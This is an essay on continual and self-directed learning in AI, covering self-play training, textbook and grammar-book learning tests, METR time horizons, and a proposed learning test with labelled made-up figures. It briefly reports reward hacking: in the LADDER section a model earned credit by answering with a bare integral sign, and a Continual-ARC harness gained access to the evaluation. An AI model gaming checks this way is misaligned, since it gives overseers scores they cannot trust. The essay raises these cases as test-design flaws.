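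Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm he and his colleagues tested in experiments published in 2024. The algorithm keeps resetting a few little-used parts of a network so that the network can still learn after a long series of tasks. That solves a real problem, but a network can keep learning well and still forget what it knew before. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. The published experiments used far smaller networks, so a cure at that scale is still only a prediction.

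Notes should be enough for many things an assistant must remember, such as allergies, prices and a customer's habits, once harnesses store and load them properly. General skills change more slowly, and developers already update them by training a new model every few months. Fast weight updates would matter most for a skill that is new, hard to describe in words and needed before the next release, such as handling an unfamiliar robot gripper or working in a branch of mathematics that didn't exist last year. The 29% saving on new rules is evidence that weights can hold useful skill that a model's notes fail to capture, but it comes from a small model copying a better one. Sutton and Javed's case would be much stronger if a frontier model, learning from its own experience without a teacher, gained a similar advantage over rereading a record of that experience.

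## Learning calculus without help

A student who learns calculus from a book without a teacher still gets help from the book's author, who has decided to put limits before derivatives, written the exercises and printed some of the answers at the back. In a stricter sense, learning without help would mean working calculus out with no book at all. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz came close to that in the seventeenth century, but they built on other people's methods for finding tangents and areas.

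Self-study from a textbook is the fair way to compare machines with humans at learning calculus. The learner gets the book and nothing else, and afterwards has to solve problems that it couldn't solve before. Inventing calculus is certainly the wrong standard, since almost no human would meet it. Nearly everyone learns calculus from books and teachers, so it also seems unfair to mark a machine down for having read textbooks in training. But training differs from self-study, because a student with a textbook makes decisions that somebody else makes for a model in training.

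Self-study involves five jobs.

| Job | Student with a textbook | Model in ordinary post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a gap | The student can't follow a physics lecture | The developer sees a low test score |
| Choosing material | The student picks the book and the chapters, and the author has set their order | The developer picks the problems |
| Practising | The student does the exercises | The model makes the attempts |
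| Checking answers | The student looks at the back of the book or tests the result | A grader supplied by the developer scores them |
| Deciding when to stop | The student | The developer |

Calculus is unusually well suited to self-study because students can check an integral by differentiating it, whereas people learning to write wedding speeches have no such test. For example, a student who thinks the integral of 2x cos(x²) is sin(x²) + C can differentiate that answer and get back 2x cos(x²), which confirms it. Checking is much easier than solving because differentiation follows fixed rules, while integration often takes a clever guess.

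### Five tiers of autonomy

*Continual Learning Exam* ranks systems by how much of their own learning they direct. Each tier requires the abilities of the tiers below it.

- *T1*: Fixed rules determine what the agent learns from, when and how it updates, and what it keeps.
- *T2*: The agent makes these decisions itself while it works, for goals that somebody else sets within one family of tasks. It uses feedback to check and revise what it has learned.
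- *T3*: The agent adapts this way of learning to unfamiliar fields, and people don't have to design a new procedure for each one.
- *T4*: The agent does research on a problem that somebody else supplies. It plans the investigation and works out how to check the findings.
- *T5*: The agent also chooses its own research problems.

The paper places current systems such as Claude Cowork and Codex at T1, with the beginnings of T2, because they can choose what to save and reuse within memory procedures that people designed. A student who works through a calculus textbook for a course is at T2, and one who can then learn German or bookkeeping the same way is at T3. The scale has no obvious place for a student who realises that they need calculus, because goals come from outside the learner at every level below T5, and T5 is about research.

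Requiring a learner to pass every lower tier before reaching a higher one may suit people better than machines. When Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis in August, it tried hundreds of approaches and had copies of itself check them, which looks like T4 work. Nobody has shown that it could also learn an unfamiliar field at T3.

### A subject the model has not read

Every frontier model has been trained on a great deal of calculus, so a test of self-study needs another subject or another model, such as one trained only on text from before a certain date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It should know nothing of digital computers, so they tested whether models like it could learn Python, a programming language from 1991, from a few examples in the context window.

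The models had 100 attempts at each of a set of standard programming problems. Models trained on old text did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions, but it is a long way from learning to program.

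The comparison also puts the old-text models at a disadvantage unrelated to self-study. Software transcribed their training text from scanned pages and made many mistakes. In controlled experiments, training on such text was only 30% as efficient as training on copies typed by people, or about 70% as efficient after simple cleaning.

It is also hard to keep later facts out of the training data. An earlier version of the model had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one has information about the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for such leaks with descriptions of 2,344 dated events from 1700 to 2025. It measures how surprising each description is to a model. Surprise should rise for events after the cutoff, and it does, though the rise starts slightly early. The models also answer questions about the events. A correct answer about an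 event after the cutoff is a sign of a leak, but this test can miss leaks about earlier events, which a model may have learned about from modern accounts.

A training cutoff of 1930 is too late for testing whether a model can learn calculus, which had been in textbooks for more than two centuries by then. A Chinese model with an earlier cutoff might work. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840, and the first Chinese textbook of European calculus, a translation, was published in 1859. An experimenter could give that book to a model that had read almost nothing on the subject. The model would have to be trained from scratch, because further training on old books doesn't remove what a modern model already knows. It would also have to be able to follow a mathematical argument, and there may not be enough old text to train a model that can.

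An experimenter can instead invent a formal system and write a textbook for it. Suppose the book defines an operation T by T(f)(x) = f(2x) − f(x). Then T(x²) = 4x² − x² = 3x² and T(x³) = 7x³, while T of any constant is zero. Reversing T resembles integration. If T(f) = 7x³ + 3x², then f is x³ + x² + C, and a program can check this by putting in a few values of x. But the product rule differs from the one in ordinary calculus:

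T(fg) = f T(g) + g T(f) + T(f) T(g)

A learner who falls back on the ordinary rule leaves out the last term and gets 2x² for T(x²). This system is close to one mathematicians already study, so a frontier model might recognise it. A real test would need less familiar rules.

*CL-bench* (2026) tests learning from unfamiliar texts on a larger scale, with 500 texts and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Each task has about 17 marking criteria, and according to *From Context to Skills* (2026), a task of this kind counts as solved only if the answer meets all of them. A model with a 92% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would get about the same score, so GPT-5.1 may have learned much of what was in the texts. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

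### One grammar book

The best-known test of learning from a book uses Kalamang, a language that linguists documented only recently. In Machine Translation from One Book, which Tanzer and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model translates between Kalamang and English using a 500-page grammar, a word list and several hundred translated sentences. *Cartridges* (2025) notes that the language has virtually no presence on the web, so the model can't have learned much of it in training.

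A grammar book contains many translated example sentences as well as explanations, so models that seemed in early results to learn a language by reading its grammar could have been using only the examples. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the examples from the explanations and gave them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored each translation out of 100 by how far it shared short runs of letters and words with a reference translation.

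| What the model had in view | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples and word pairs | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's example sentences with word-by-word notes | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples and word pairs make up less than a fifth of the book but provide nearly all of its benefit for translation. When the model also had the word list and 400 more translated sentences, it scored 46.6 translating into English with the book's example sentences and 46.1 with the whole book. Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that the model could use the book's explanations effectively for translation. However, the explanations alone raised the score well above the starting level, perhaps because they mention Kalamang words.

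The book may be part of the problem, since its author wrote it for linguists rather than learners. The model also made better use of grammar in another form. Aycock and colleagues gave it a long list of facts about the language, such as its word order, and asked it to pick the correct sentence from pairs in which the words of one sentence had been rearranged. With this list and the example sentences, it did up to 8% better than with the whole book.

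These 2024 results come from a small, cheap model, and a current frontier model might get much more out of the explanations. They still show that a good score after reading a book could come from understanding the explanations or from imitating the examples. *Speaking of Language* (2026) observes that people often learn from explicit explanations and apply them to new examples, and argues that we should expect the same of models. In calculus, a learner who only imitates worked examples can differentiate x⁵ after seeing x³ and x⁴, but working out how fast the water level rises in a cone-shaped tank requires knowing what a derivative means.

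Invented languages such as Klingon and Esperanto also appear in models' training data, so they are a less useful alternative than they might seem. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 21 such languages. Open models did better when a language borrowed its words from natural ones. For example, Interlingua's phrase "libere e equal in dignitate" is easy to guess, while Kotava has no familiar-looking words. Supplying a vocabulary raised one model's score by 9.8 points on languages like Kotava and by 5.1 points on languages like Interlingua.

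Jeong and colleagues also trained models on translated sentences in eight of the languages, and the models learned all eight. In languages whose words were all invented, the models barely improved over the first 16,000 tokens and then improved steeply. In the other languages, borrowed words gave the models a head start that did not come from learning the new material.

### Tasks that a model sets itself

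A student who runs out of exercises can make some up. The difficulty is choosing good ones. A system that gets a reward for whatever surprises it may end up watching random static on a television, which is always surprising and has nothing to teach. Researchers therefore proposed rewarding *learning progress*, which is how much the learner's error falls:

reward = error before practice − error after practice

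Static earns nothing under this rule, because practice doesn't make it more predictable. Tasks that the learner has already mastered earn nothing either.

*Self-play* provides suitable tasks in another way. When a chess program plays against itself, its opponent improves at the same rate as it does, so the games stay challenging, and the rules decide who won. Most subjects have no opponent and no referee. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use a code runner as the referee. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, for instance a program that returns the second-largest number in a list, the input [4, 9, 7] and the output 7. Training repeats these steps:

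1. *Propose.* The model sees some of its earlier tasks and writes a different one.
2. *Validate.* The code runner executes the program. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden functions or give different outputs on two runs.
3. *Hide.* The software removes one of the three parts. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that gives the output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.
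4. *Solve.* The same model attempts the task, and the code runner checks the answer. Any input that produces the right output counts. A program that the model writes also has to work for pairs it hasn't seen.
5. *Update.* The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the model better at both setting and solving tasks.

A correct solution earns a reward of 1. Proposing a task earns 1 − s, where s is the share of several attempts at the task that succeed. The proposal earns nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. With eight attempts, proposing a task that the model solves once earns 0.875, and proposing one that it solves seven times earns 0.125.

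Zhao and colleagues say that this formula favours tasks of moderate difficulty, but it gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the model can solve at all. It also measures difficulty rather than progress. For example, if a program scrambles its input and returns a single digit, the model might guess right about one time in ten. The task would earn a high reward whenever at least one guess succeeded, even though the model could learn hardly anything from it.

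With this method, a programming model with 7 billion weights improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests. It also improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, even though it practised only programming. Its overall average of 50.4% was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems collected by people. Larger models gained more from the method.

The "zero" in the name means that nobody supplied a set of practice problems. The model had already been pretrained on plenty of programs and mathematics. The gains also depended on the starting model, since a Llama model of similar size gained only 3.2 points overall, compared with 10.2 for the programming model. The researchers still chose programming as the subject, wrote the rewards and built the checks, so the model chose only the exercises.

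### Practising integration

Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) applied a similar idea to calculus in *LADDER*. They took 110 integrals that GPT-4o could solve but a Llama model with 3 billion weights couldn't, and used 100 of them for testing. For each of the other ten, the Llama model wrote about 500 variants, most meant to be easier, then easier versions of those, down to three levels. It then practised on the variants and earned rewards for correct answers.

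A program checked each answer by computing the integral numerically over short intervals around five random points, and accepted answers that agreed to within 1%. Early on, the model learned to get credit for answers such as the integral sign itself, so the researchers added filters to prevent this.

| Method | Test integrals solved |
|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 1% |
| Original model, ten attempts | 2% |
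| Practice on the ten original integrals | Never above 3%, then 0% |
| Practice on the model's own variants | 82% |

Ten attempts hardly helped the original model, so practice did more than make it reliable at something it could already do now and then. It also needed the easier problems. The training algorithm compares the attempts at one problem with each other and gives each the value

A = (r − average reward) ÷ standard deviation

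where r is the attempt's own reward. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets a value of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so the algorithm makes the successful method more likely. If all eight fail, they have the same reward, and nothing distinguishes a promising attempt from a hopeless one.

The model's variants were not always easier than the original problems. In the paper's own example, the model starts from the integral of (x² + 1) ÷ (x⁴ + 2x² + 1) and proposes x² ÷ (x⁴ + 1) as an easier variant. But the first denominator is (x² + 1)², so the original reduces to 1 ÷ (x² + 1), a standard integral, and the variant is much harder. About 8% of the variants were practically unsolvable. These wasted computation but did little harm, because problems that the model never solves don't affect its weights.

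A larger model, with 7 billion weights, improved from 50% to 73% on the 2025 qualifying exam for an integration contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where most entrants score between 15% and 30%. Entrants have 20 minutes for 20 questions, so their scores reflect speed more than how well they could integrate with more time.

Simonds and Yoshiyama then had the model build a *test-time curriculum*, a set of practice problems for one test question. For each question it still got wrong, the model wrote about 800 variants, practised on them for 100 training steps and tried again. This raised the score to 90%. That figure is generous because a question counted as solved if any attempt during this practice passed the numerical check, as if a student could keep checking answers during an exam. The procedure also resets the weights after each question, so the model doesn't carry over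 what it learned from one integral to the next.

A Llama model trained with LADDER is like a student who has read the textbook and is now doing exercises. Its pretraining data included calculus, but it couldn't use it well. People decided that it should learn integration, chose the first ten problems, built the checker and ended the training when the score stopped rising. Both LADDER and Absolute Zero are mostly at T1 in the terms of *Continual Learning Exam*, because the models write their own problems but learn from them by fixed rules.

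### Feedback from a teacher and from oneself

Agents more often learn by writing instructions for later use. *From Context to Skills* describes a way to do this from an unfamiliar text without outside feedback. One agent writes challenges about the text, another attempts them, and both record skills in writing. However, the agents may share a misunderstanding and write it into the skills.

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of writing skills, which are instructions for an agent, on 20 kinds of task, including filling in court forms and planning meetings. In each method, one agent saw a single example of a task and wrote instructions for it. A separate agent, always running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used the instructions on several versions of the task. In the self-feedback method, the writing agent tried out its instructions, reviewed what happened and revised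 them. In the teacher method, it could question a teacher who had seen human-written instructions and gave hints without revealing them.

| Source of the instructions | Tasks solved, average over six writing models |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2% |
| Model, one draft | 30.4% |
| Model, revised with self-feedback | 31.1% |
| Model, revised with a teacher's hints | 27.5% |
| Model, following a structured procedure | 27.3% |
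| People | 74.5% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude from a further experiment, with four rounds of writing, that repeated revision brings real gains mainly through external feedback. With self-feedback, accuracy rose after the first revision and then fell sharply, and the instructions covered no more of the important points than before. With a teacher's feedback, accuracy kept rising through the fourth round.

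That experiment used only one of the six task categories and one writing model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the main results, by contrast, self-feedback did slightly better than the teacher on average, though the results differed by model family. Instructions written with a teacher did 4.5 points better than those written with self-feedback for the three Claude models, but almost 12 points worse for the three Gemini models. Part of the reason may be that the teacher's hints led to longer instructions, which the agent doing the task ignored more often.

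The four-round result is plausible, however, because a learner that marks its own work tends to approve its own mistakes. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, then approves 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Only 66% of the approved answers are right, so practising on them would reinforce many errors. If an independent check passes 90% of the right answers and only 5% of the wrong ones, 96% of the answers that pass are right.

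### Where answers can be checked

These results suggest that self-directed learning has progressed unevenly because it works where a program can check the answers and stalls elsewhere. Programs can check integrals and code, and models improved a lot at both integration and programming by practising on problems they wrote themselves. Simonds and Yoshiyama expect the same approach to work wherever checking is easier than solving, including formal proofs in Lean.

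The explanation needs a correction, because every task in SkillLearnBench also has a program that checks the result. The self-feedback method didn't receive the program's pass-or-fail result. Learning stalled on checkable tasks because the learner couldn't see this result, so learning depends on the information that reaches the learner, not just on whether a task can be checked. An experimenter could test this by telling the self-feedback agent after each round whether it had passed. If accuracy then kept rising, the missing result would explain the stall.

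A check isn't enough by itself either. The Llama model had a working checker when it practised on the ten original integrals, but it learned nothing. In Lenton and colleagues' test of returning puzzles, the small Qwen model was told after every attempt whether its grid was right, but training it on rewards alone still failed. A learner also needs problems within its reach and a check that it can't pass by leaving an integral sign in its answer.

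There is much less evidence that learning stalls in subjects without automatic checks. Most researchers choose subjects with such checks because these are the easiest to study, so few have seriously tried others. Skills can also spread from checkable subjects to others. Practice in programming improved Zhao and colleagues' model in mathematics, though it had not been asked to practise mathematics. But mathematics has exact answers too, so the result doesn't show that the model would also improve at tasks without them, such as planning a wedding.

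A model could use a textbook to check its work without special software, by covering up the solution to each worked example, attempting the problem, and then comparing its solution with the author's. This would give it information from outside itself, as the teacher's hints did. The model would still have to judge whether an argument different from the author's was also valid, which is often the hardest part of studying alone. For a new kind of mathematics, Lean could check its answers if somebody had first stated the definitions correctly.

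### Who sets up the problem

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, thinks that such successes are weak evidence of general intelligence because people have done the difficult part beforehand. He calls this dependence on people *anthropogenic debt*. He lists seventeen things that people supply, including the training data, network design, choice of problems, measures of progress and prompt, while the model only adjusts its weights.

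Roitblat's argument relies on a distinction by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon. A *well-structured* problem, such as chess, has a definite test for a solution, a known set of possible states and a known set of moves. Most problems in life are *ill-structured*, so the solver must first decide what the problem is. Roitblat thinks that AI succeeds when a person turns an ill-structured problem into a well-structured one, and that the person deserves most of the credit.

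Roitblat argues that current models can report insights that people have published but can't find new ones. He gives the example of a chessboard that has lost two opposite corners, both red, and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. They can't, because each domino covers one red square and one black one, and the board now has 30 red squares and 32 black ones. A computer could try every arrangement, but the answer is obvious once someone thinks of counting the colours, which is the hard part.

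The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against that last claim, since models have solved problems that had no published solution. They are much weaker evidence against the rest of his argument. Mathematicians had stated the Riemann hypothesis precisely more than a century earlier, and Lean could check a proof of it, so it was a well-structured problem in Simon's sense even though it was hard to solve.

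The list of seventeen things is also less damaging than it looks. Many of the items, such as the number of layers and how the layers connect, correspond to what evolution gives a student, and schools and textbooks supply much of the structure a student uses to learn calculus. If such help disqualifies a machine, it also disqualifies people. The items that matter for the comparison are the ones a student handles alone, such as choosing problems and judging progress.

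Models have begun to do some of the work that Roitblat's list assigns to people. In Absolute Zero and LADDER, the model writes most of its training problems. Models have taken over much less of the evaluation, since people still wrote the program that decides what counts as correct in both systems. Roitblat cites a formula by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which learning equals representation plus evaluation plus optimisation, and says that people provide the representation and evaluation.

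AI systems have made almost no progress in noticing gaps in their own knowledge. People chose what these systems would learn, whether integration, Python puzzles or Kalamang, and Zhong and colleagues told their agents which task to write instructions for. A student who gets lost in a physics lecture has to work out that the trouble is calculus rather than physics, and nobody has given AI systems that task.

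## Tests that would show the gap closing

Researchers have proposed practical tests of general intelligence for decades. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". His list covers a wide range of human abilities, but a machine could have all of them without having learned any from experience.

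### Coffee, a degree and a job

In the *coffee test*, usually credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter a stranger's home, find the coffee, water and a mug, and make coffee. Ben Goertzel proposed the *robot college student test*, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes the same classes as human students and earns a degree. Nils Nilsson's *employment test*, from 2005, measures what fraction of paid human jobs a machine could do acceptably. He hoped that a single system that people could teach would do these jobs, rather than thousands of specialised ones.

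A system could pass each of these tests without learning generally. A company could build a robot that only makes coffee. In 2024 Figure AI showed a humanoid robot that had learned to use a coffee machine from videos, but this didn't show that the robot could do a degree. A frontier model has already been trained on the textbooks for most degrees, so it could pass many exams without learning anything at the university. The share of jobs that machines can do could also rise because engineers write a new program for each job.

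The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assesses GPT-6 Astra against many such tests, but for two it cites only evidence from earlier GPT models. One is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. The other is the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain.

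Astra did well in the ARC-AGI-3 games, and OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. If that score includes partial credit, it should be compared with the 54.8% Opus 4.8 scored in June. If it doesn't, the comparison is with Opus 4.8's 20.6%. The AGI Society lists evaluations of Astra in reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. None of these involves a stranger's kitchen or a university course, so they can't show whether Astra would pass the coffee and student tests. The professional tasks are relevant to the employment test, but completing sample tasks falls far short of holding a job for a year.

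The comparison also includes ten tasks that Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose for a bet. Success at eight would count as strong evidence of generality. One task is to learn almost any new video game within hours, which is close to what ARC-AGI-3 tests. Another is to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Very few people could do that, so a machine's failure wouldn't show that it learns less generally than people.

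The AI researcher Toby Walsh tells Information Age that no single test for AGI exists yet, and that ARC-AGI-3 measures only a specific part of it. A test of general learning could be narrower than a test for AGI, because it doesn't have to cover everything people can do.

### Length of task

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a measure without a pass mark. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, in the time a human expert takes, that the model is predicted to complete with a given reliability. The usual figure is the 50% horizon. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on every task, times people on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

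P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes an expert t hours, h is the 50% horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the model completes half of 16-hour tasks and 80% of 4-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, but said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Estimates of shorter horizons are also uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

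In November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, have a time horizon of about one human working week, and that this horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The models did worse on work that required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful.

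A long task isn't necessarily a new one. Typing up several thousand handwritten receipts could take a person a week without requiring any new skill after the first receipt, while an unfamiliar ARC puzzle may take half a minute. METR also times people who already know the field. If an expert repairs a program in eight hours, that figure excludes the years the expert spent learning to program, just as the model's result excludes its pretraining. METR's time horizon therefore compares models and people who are already trained, and it is weak evidence of how quickly either would learn a new kind of work.

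A model can also get a longer horizon by making fewer mistakes, without learning anything new. Suppose it makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate of λ per hour of human work. It then completes a task of t hours with probability e^(−λt), and its 50% horizon is 0.693 ÷ λ. Going from one fatal mistake every 23 hours to one every 58 hours would lengthen the horizon from 16 hours to 40 hours, or a working week.

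The length of the tasks a system can complete is some evidence, though weak, that it can handle novelty, because a week of real work usually brings a problem that nobody expected. But METR's tasks may contain fewer such problems than ordinary jobs. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that they are limited to programming and AI research. METR (2026) says its tasks are all self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to mark them. He cites OpenAI's data on its own work, where the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

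### What a test of learning has to rule out

Several things other than general learning could explain why an AI system shops well in a country it has never encountered, and a good test has to rule out each of them.

Developers who know the tasks could solve them in advance, so the tasks must not be known to them either. Lenton and colleagues check outside entries to Continual-ARC, their test of recurring grid puzzles, on 50 private rules. Six agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 98 candidate rules, and software selected the 50. This keeps the rules from developers, though a Claude model might have an advantage over its competitors on puzzles written by another Claude model.

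The tester may also help without meaning to. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early twentieth century, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was reacting to tiny movements by his questioners. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* uses the horse as an example of how intelligence tests go wrong. Today's equivalent is a tester who rewrites the prompt until the model succeeds. A test should therefore count every hint, worked example, question and failed attempt. It should also prevent the learner from getting help elsewhere. In an early run of Continual-ARC, one harness gained access to the evaluation itself.

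A system sometimes does well because it could already do the task. A tester can check for this by giving the same task to a copy whose memory has been wiped beforehand. The comparison needs many runs, because chance differences can look like learning. Lenton and colleagues compared two sets of memory-wiped runs of GLM-5.3 Flash on new rules. One set appeared to need 13% less help than the other (95% interval −1% to 26%), even though neither could remember anything.

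Something learned an hour ago may still be in the context window, so the test should repeat tasks after a gap, with details changed to make the old answers wrong. The gap has to include enough other work to fill the context window several times and give the system a chance to overwrite its notes. Waiting a month isn't enough for a model with fixed weights, because its stored information doesn't fade with time.

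A learner may also have stored a solution for each task without learning anything more general, so the test needs held-out tasks. Lenton and colleagues told GLM to build its programs from small functions that other tasks could reuse. By the end it had saved 75 functions, but 21 of its 25 programs just called a function containing the whole solution, and only one function was used by two programs. With this library, GLM needed 64% less help on old rules but not measurably less on new ones.

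The same system must do every task, or the test may combine the strengths of several systems. OpenAI says that an unreleased model produced its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and that Astra formalised and checked it, so the AGI Society doesn't count the discovery as Astra's. The harness must also stay the same. The system may change its own notes or weights, but nobody else may adjust the system between tasks.

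Finally, people have to take the test under the same conditions as the AI systems. Otherwise the designers may set a standard people can't meet, or count success on a task anyone would find easy. No person has tried Continual-ARC's private rules, for example. Researchers can't erase a person's memory of the earlier task, so the control group has to be different people who skip it.

### Two countries and a textbook

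A test of all three parts of the example can use the invented countries suggested earlier for measuring transfer and add shopping in a simulated on-screen town.

1. *Freeze the system.* The developer hands over the weights and the harness, and only the system itself may change anything from then on.
2. *First country.* Under randomly generated rules, the learner makes ten shopping trips, each for different dinners, with a budget and an allergy.
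3. *Gap.* The learner does unrelated office work. People come back after a month.
4. *Second country.* The learner makes ten more trips. Some rules are the same as in the first country, some have changed and a few are new.
5. *Return.* The learner goes back to the first country with new shopping lists.
6. *Textbook.* The learner studies an invented branch of mathematics.

Each question to a local resident counts as one unit of help, as does each mistake. A failed trip counts as ten, so the learner can't lower its total by giving up. All the results below are made up.

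| Help used in the second country | AI system | People |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier task | 40 | 30 |
| After an unrelated job | 38 | 29 |
| After the first country | 24 | 15 |

The AI system needs 40 units from scratch and 24 after the first country, so it saves 16 units, or 40%. Doing the unrelated job first saves two units, so general practice with the software could account for only two of the 16. People save 50%, a larger share but only 15 units. The published results should include both the percentage and the number of units, since a system that starts out badly has more to save.

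The total may still not show how a system managed with less help. Two systems could both use 24 units, for example, so the tester also records which rule each question or mistake concerned.

| Rules in the second country | Either system from scratch | System A after the first country | System B after the first country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the first | 20 | 2 | 9 |
| Changed | 15 | 17 | 12 |
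| New | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| **Total** | **40** | **24** | **24** |

System A has copied the first country's rules. This helps where they still apply and hurts where they have changed, so its transfer on the changed rules is −13%. System B remembers less but does better on the changed and new rules, perhaps because it has learned to check labels and opening days before relying on them. Both systems save 40%, but System B's result is better evidence of general learning.

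One pair of countries isn't enough, because some countries are easier than others. If the help used varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 units, and the runs are independent, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 14. Over 20 pairs of countries, the standard error of the average difference is about 3. An average saving of 16 units would be convincing, but a saving of 4 could easily be chance.

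The return trip tests retention. If a memory-wiped copy needs 40 units in the first country and the returning learner needs 6, the learner has kept most of what it learned. If the learner also needs 40, it has forgotten the country or can't find its notes. Needing more than 40 would suggest that the second country's rules are interfering with what it learned in the first.

The last test uses a textbook to check whether the learner can direct its own study. The learner gets a job as a customs clerk in the second country, where officials calculate duties with an invented mathematical operation. The office has ten books, and only one explains the operation. Nobody tells the learner what it doesn't understand. It has to work out why it can't do the sample calculations, find the right book, choose exercises, and decide when to take an exam made up of held-out problems. Some of these problems are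 unlike any worked example in the book.

| What the learner gets | Exam problems solved (made-up figures) |
|---|---|
| Sample calculations only | 20% |
| The book's worked examples, without the explanations | 45% |
| The whole book, with advice to read it | 80% |
| All ten books, with no advice | 70% |

In this example, the explanations add 35 points to the score the learner could get by imitating examples. Having to find the right book lowers the score by 10 points. Each row requires a fresh copy of the system, or a separate group of people in the human version. The learner should not get any results from the examiner's checking program before the exam, because a student working alone wouldn't have that program.

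The strongest evidence for general learning would come from a single system that did well in all three parts. After working in the first country, it would need much less help in the second than it would after an unrelated job, and it would do no worse on the changed rules than if it had started from scratch. It would still know the first country after the gap. It would also find the right book and use it to solve problems it couldn't solve otherwise. If its results were within the range of ordinary people's, the claim that no AI system can do all three would be false for the parts that fit on a screen. The testers should set that range before they see any results. It shouldn't matter whether the system learned through notes or new weights.

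It would be evidence against general learning if a system needed a lot of help in the second country whether or not it remembered the first, or if remembering the first reduced the help it needed only where the rules are the same. A system that learns the mathematics when someone gives it the book, but never looks for the book itself, can learn from material it is given but can't direct its own study. If the memory-wiped copy needs only two units of help in the second country, remembering the first can make little difference, so the designers have to invent a stranger country.

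The simulated town leaves out physical tasks such as reaching for a jar and carrying the bags home. A robot could take the test in a mock supermarket, but the testers would have to score dropped jars separately from forgotten rules.

### What existing benchmarks cover

Existing benchmarks meet many of these requirements. The table also includes the test of translating Kalamang from one grammar book. One of the researchers studied the same materials to provide a human score.

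| Requirement | METR's time horizon | ARC-AGI-3 | Kalamang from one book | Continual-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks unknown to developers | Partly | Yes, hidden games | Less so since publication in 2023 | Only on the private rules |
| Experience and help counted | No | Yes, moves | No | Yes |
| Memory-wiped control | No | No | A run without the book | Yes |
| Tasks that return after gaps | No | No | No | Yes |
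| Held-out tasks | No learning phase | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One unchanged system | Yes | Yes, within one harness | Yes | Yes |
| Human learners | Experts, not learners | Yes | One person | No |

Lenton and colleagues screened about two hundred benchmarks and methods and found none that combined all five properties they wanted, including new versions of tasks that return after varying gaps and a penalty for using feedback. Some come close on one property. PATH-Bench, for instance, repeats the same task after every six to twelve others. Continual-ARC covers the most requirements in the table, but all its tasks are grid puzzles. None of the four benchmarks tests the same learner on an errand and then on a textbook, or tests whether it recognizes what it needs to study.

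### When the test becomes a target

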